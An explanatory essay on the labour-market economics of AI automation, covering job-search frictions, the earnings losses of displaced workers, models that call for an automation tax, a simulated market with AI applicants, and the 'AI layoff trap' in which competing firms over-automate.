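In most of the long-run models, everyone who wants a job has one. But a drafter who loses a job rarely starts another within days, and some people stay out of work for a year or settle for much lower pay. Lower wages would in principle remove any surplus of workers, because employers hire more people when labour is cheaper, but wages fall slowly. Finding a job also takes time, and old skills lose value. People without work spend less, which can lead to others losing their jobs.

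### Why a surplus does not clear at once

Unemployed people and vacancies exist side by side because it takes time for them to find each other. Economists describe this with a matching function, in which the number of hires depends on both. One version is

hires per period = 0.6 × √(job seekers × vacancies)

With 100 job seekers and 100 vacancies, firms make 60 hires, so each person has a 60% chance of finding work. If layoffs double the number of job seekers and vacancies stay the same, hires rise only to 85 and each person's chance falls to 42%. A wave of automation therefore also lengthens the search for people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

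Job seekers could offer to work for less than a firm's existing staff, but employers often turn such offers down. One explanation, which Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz gave in 1984, is that firms pay more than they have to so that workers have something to lose if they shirk. The threat of dismissal would mean little if workers could find an equally good job the next day. When unemployment rises, the threat becomes more serious, so firms can pay less. David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald later found that higher unemployment goes with lower wages in more than a dozen countries. If Shapiro and Stiglitz are right, wages fall because people are unemployed, so flexible wages can't prevent unemployment altogether.

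### What displaced workers lose

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) provides the standard estimates of the cost of job loss, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next 20 years, these men lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%, with later losses discounted by 5% a year. For a man who earned $60,000, the losses are $84,000 and $168,000, equivalent to about 11% and 22% of his pay in each of the 20 years. The estimates cover men under 50 who had been in the job for at least three years, according to NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, so they may not apply to women or recent hires.

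Time spent looking for work explains only part of the loss. Davis and von Wachter found that a standard model of job search predicted only a quarter of the losses they had observed, and that its predictions hardly depended on the state of the economy. Most of the rest is lower pay in the next job. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of displaced workers’ long-term earnings losses*, found that the hourly wages of people who lost their jobs in the Great Recession dropped at once and recovered slowly if at all. Losing a high-paying employer accounted for only 11% of the fall in earnings. The main causes appear to be that some of the workers' skills were useful only in the old job, and that the old job happened to suit them well.

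Technology is one reason skills lose value. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, measured how the skills employers ask for in online vacancies had changed in each occupation. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in the worker's old occupation require skills the worker lacks, so the worker moves to an occupation where the old skills are still useful but pay less.

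Goldman Sachs reached a similar conclusion from 40 years of data, according to Fortune (2026). People who lost jobs in occupations disrupted by technology took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their pay loss was over 3% larger. They often moved into more routine jobs. Those aged 25 to 35 at the time also built up less wealth, mostly because they bought homes later. The 3% is much smaller than Braxton and Taska's 45% because it compares two groups who both lost their jobs, which leaves out any pay the second group lost because of technology.

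### Automation that is too fast for workers who cannot borrow

A displaced worker whose income is going to recover would naturally borrow until it does, but few banks will lend to someone without a job. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that when displaced workers struggle to borrow, firms automate too quickly, even by a standard that gives no weight to equality.

In their model, a worker whose occupation is automated must wait for a chance to move to another, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and is permanently 18% less productive afterwards. The worker's income is therefore lowest in the early years. At an interest rate of 2%, a firm treats a dollar today as worth $1.02 next year, while a displaced worker with no savings might give up $1.20 next year for a dollar today. Slower automation is in effect this kind of trade, because it raises the worker's income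 now but lowers output later. Firms have no reason to consider this when deciding how fast to automate.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted the model to the automation of routine work in the United States since 1980. Without intervention, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years, but at the best pace it would take 22. A tax on investment in automation could slow it to that pace. The tax would start at about 5%, rise to between 6.5% and 7% over a decade, and fall to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations would gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. The overall gain would be 0.20%.

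The overall gain of 0.20% is small, and the tax leaves most people slightly worse off. But the model reproduces a pay gap between occupations that took 15 years to open halfway, and Beraja and Zorzi report that the gains are larger when the gap opens faster, as it might with AI. Paying displaced workers directly would not delay automation, but giving those workers the same benefit as the tax would cost about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total. Beraja and Zorzi also point out that many tax codes subsidise investment, so a government could slow automation by temporarily cutting the subsidy instead of introducing a tax.

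### A simulated labour market with AI applicants

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, workers can always find a job eventually. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) simulates a labour market in which people compete with AI systems for each vacancy. It has 300 people and 25 firms that start with eight positions each, and wages are fixed. People find vacancies through the matching function above, while each AI system applies to five firms in every period. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who can do the job, and add positions when the extra output is worth more than it costs. They dismiss a person if replacing them with an AI system would save more over 12 periods than the dismissal costs. With a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.7 and a dismissal cost of 2, the saving is 3.6, so the firm dismisses the person.

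Fofanah ran each version 30 times and compared every run with one that had no AI but was otherwise the same.

| ε | Change in unemployment rate | Change in people employed | Positions without AI | Positions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +7.2 points | −22 | 245 | 291 |
| 2 | +4.1 points | −12 | 250 | 312 |
| 4 | +0.7 points | −2 | 263 | 349 |
| 8 | +0.3 points | −1 | 277 | 367 |

AI does about a third of the work in every row. It fills new positions when buyers respond strongly to lower prices, and otherwise takes positions that people would have held. Unemployment rises because AI can fill the new positions too, even though all four values of ε are above 1, where Bessen's basic rule predicts more jobs.

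With an ε of 2, the unemployment gap reaches 9.1 points soon after AI arrives, narrows to 2.9 and ends at 4.5. Firms dismiss about 22 people per run, who then compete with everyone else for the remaining vacancies, and 94% of them find work again at some point. Even when dismissal is too expensive to be worthwhile, five fewer people have jobs, because AI fills some of the openings. Laws that protect existing staff would therefore prevent only part of the loss, and the rest would fall on people looking for work, as it has on young Americans in the ADP payroll records.

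More expensive AI does more damage. If it costs as much as a person, firms dismiss nobody but expand less, which raises unemployment by 9.2 percentage points. So-so automation has the same drawback. But this result depends heavily on Fofanah's hiring rules, since AI's only advantage to a firm at that price is that it is always available.

A simulation can show what follows from a set of rules, including effects that are hard to foresee, such as cheaper AI causing less unemployment, but it can't show that real firms follow those rules. The narrow margins of error in Fofanah's paper reflect only chance differences between runs, and Fofanah warns that the results "put no numbers on real markets". In the simulation, there are about 250 positions for 300 people even without AI, so at least a sixth are out of work. The simulation also can't represent industries where ε is below 1, which Autor and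 Salomons' results suggest are common. Because wages are fixed, it can't show how much of the surplus labour a fall in pay would remove.

### Surplus workers in informal jobs

Many people can't afford to be unemployed. In Latin America, about half of all workers have informal jobs, without labour protection or benefits, and someone who loses a formal job can often start selling food or repairing phones within days. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) model such an economy, in which formal firms use workers, machines and imported AI, while informal businesses use only labour. Each additional informal worker adds less output than the one before.

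When AI becomes cheaper and can easily replace formal workers (an elasticity of substitution of 1.5), formal employment falls and informal employment grows. If AI and workers are complements (an elasticity of 0.8), both types of employment grow. Formal employment falls only when the elasticity is above about 1.35, rather than 1, because cheaper AI also leads formal firms to produce and invest more. The average real wage rises in both cases. All the effects are very small, partly because the paper considers only a 1% fall in the price of AI.

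Nobody in this model is unemployed, and formal and informal jobs pay the same. The model therefore describes where surplus workers go but not what they lose, which in reality can include a pension, sick pay and part of their income. The unemployment rate would not count these workers. Montes-Rojas and colleagues point out that unemployment insurance would not reach them either, since it usually covers only formal workers.

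### The AI layoff trap

The usual answer to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work, assumes that someone spends the money automation saves. David George, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" that rests on this fallacy, which he says economists have been debunking for more than a century (Fortune, 2026). *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) examines what happens if much of the saved money goes unspent.

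They consider a sector with N identical firms, whose customers include the workers of all of them. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving. The worker then spends less, but this loss is spread over all N firms, so the firm that caused it bears only 1/N. Each additional job is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how fast this integration cost rises. The share of jobs that each firm automates is

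(cost saving − lost spending / N) / k

and the share that would maximise the firms' joint profit is

(cost saving − lost spending) / k

In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half their income in the sector, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost pay. Replacing a worker on $1,000 a week with AI therefore saves $700 a week. The worker's income also falls by $700, which cuts spending in the sector by $350. When there are many firms, the one that lays off the worker keeps the whole saving but bears almost none of the lost sales. For the firms as a group, the net gain is only $350. Competing firms therefore automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit.

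The table adds an assumption about integration costs, which rise evenly from nothing for the easiest job to $1,400 a week for the hardest.

| Firms in the sector | Lost spending that a firm bears per layoff | Share of jobs automated | Weekly profit per original job | Workers' weekly income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $350 | 25% | +$44 | −$175 |
| 2 | $175 | 38% | +$33 | −$263 |
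| 5 | $70 | 45% | +$16 | −$315 |
| Many | almost none | 50% | no change | −$350 |

With many firms, automation costs workers $350 a week per original job and leaves profits where they started. A firm that held back would do even worse, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales and it would save nothing on labour. Every firm would also have a reason to break an agreement to automate less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would solve the problem. At $350 per job, this tax would make competing firms stop automating at 25%. A proportional tax on profits would not change how much they automate, because the choice that maximises profit before the tax also maximises it afterwards.

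### Testing the argument

Their result depends on how owners use the money that workers no longer receive. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector, but an extension lets them spend some. If integration costs nothing, total spending stops falling once owners' spending in the sector reaches half of each dollar saved ($350 of lost spending divided by $700 saved). With integration costs, as in the table, owners' spending narrows the gap when there are few firms but not when there are many, because each firm still receives almost none of the spending it affects. This gives Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas a reply to the objection that owners are consumers too.

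The objection that owners invest remains unanswered. Profits that owners save can pay for a data centre or a block of flats, and the builders spend their wages, but the model includes no investment by owners. It also leaves out the income of AI suppliers, although the $300 a week that a firm pays them for AI goes towards chips, electricity and staff.

Falling prices are a more serious problem. Firms in the basic model produce as much as before and sell all of it, so lower spending only reduces the price. Customers therefore gain part of what firms lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas extend the model to AI that produces more than a worker does, and find that firms automate even more because each tries to take customers from the others. But they accept that their dollar measure understates what buyers gain from lower prices, and they don't claim that better AI makes people worse off overall.

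In another extension, lower wages don't remove the problem either. They make automation less attractive, but each firm still ignores the spending its rivals lose when it lays off workers. Layoffs would stop if wages fell almost to the cost of AI, because replacing workers would then save firms little. New firms entering the market make the gap larger, if anything, because each firm then bears a smaller part of the lost spending.

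The model accounts for workers who move to other sectors only through the share of lost pay that new jobs and benefits replace. The illustration assumes this share is 30%, which looks far too low beside the evidence on displaced workers. Davis and von Wachter reported losses of 11% and 22% a year, which imply that men in long-held jobs eventually recovered 89% of their pay after a layoff in good times and 78% after one in a slump. With a share of 89%, a layoff removes only about $55 of weekly spending, and competing firms automate about 9% too much rather than twice as much. With 78%, they automate about 19% too much. The share is lower in the first months after a layoff and could stay low if AI displaced millions of people at once.

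Falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap, since in most other models a technology that cuts costs raises profits or leaves them unchanged. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show. Long calculated that American companies' retained earnings have in fact grown much faster than wages.

### What a central bank can do

The model also has no central bank. When total spending falls short, a central bank can cut interest rates, which makes it cheaper for households to buy homes and for firms to invest. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, thought early in 2026 that the Federal Reserve might do so if AI job losses came sooner than forecast. The estimates of displaced workers' losses suggest that supporting demand matters a great deal, since losses were twice as large when unemployment was high. Some of that difference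 may be because firms that lay people off in a recession are in worse trouble, but weak demand is the most obvious cause. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* concludes from the estimates that structural change is very costly unless the Federal Reserve and other authorities keep demand for labour strong.

Central banks can't cut interest rates far below zero, and cuts are risky when inflation is high. American consumer prices rose by about 3.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target. Cheaper credit also makes machines cheaper to finance, so part of the extra investment may automate more jobs. And central banks can do much more about lost spending than about a lack of skills. A rate cut can create vacancies for nurses and electricians, but a contract drafter can't fill them without training.

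### The speed of displacement and the speed of re-employment

For a steady flow of layoffs, the number of people out of work because of automation is roughly

people displaced per month × average months until they find work

Briggs estimated in mid-2026 that AI was reducing American job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 a month, according to the Miami Herald. If the whole reduction came from layoffs and each person took four months to find work, AI would account for at most 60,000 unemployed people at any time, or 0.04% of workers. Briggs also considered the displacement of 9% of workers, about 15 million people. The table shows how the effect depends on how long the displacement takes. Its last column assumes that a third of the displaced workers need two years of retraining and the rest find work in four months.

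| Time over which 15 million lose their jobs | Displaced per month | Out of work at the peak, if all take four months | Out of work at the peak, if a third retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 125,000 | 0.3% of workers | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 250,000 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 years | 625,000 | 1.5% | 4.0% |

The last row is probably too low, because the table keeps search times fixed. If there are more job seekers but no more vacancies, everyone's search takes longer, and firms that lose customers advertise fewer vacancies.

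The labour surplus is temporary if people find work faster than automation displaces others, or if displacement slows before people's savings run out and their skills fade. In the table's ten-year case, most people would be out of work for a few months, and retirements alone would absorb part of the change. The surplus becomes lasting if more people lose jobs each month than find them. That could happen because AI becomes able to do the work people are retraining for before they finish, or because total spending stays too weak for firms to hire them.
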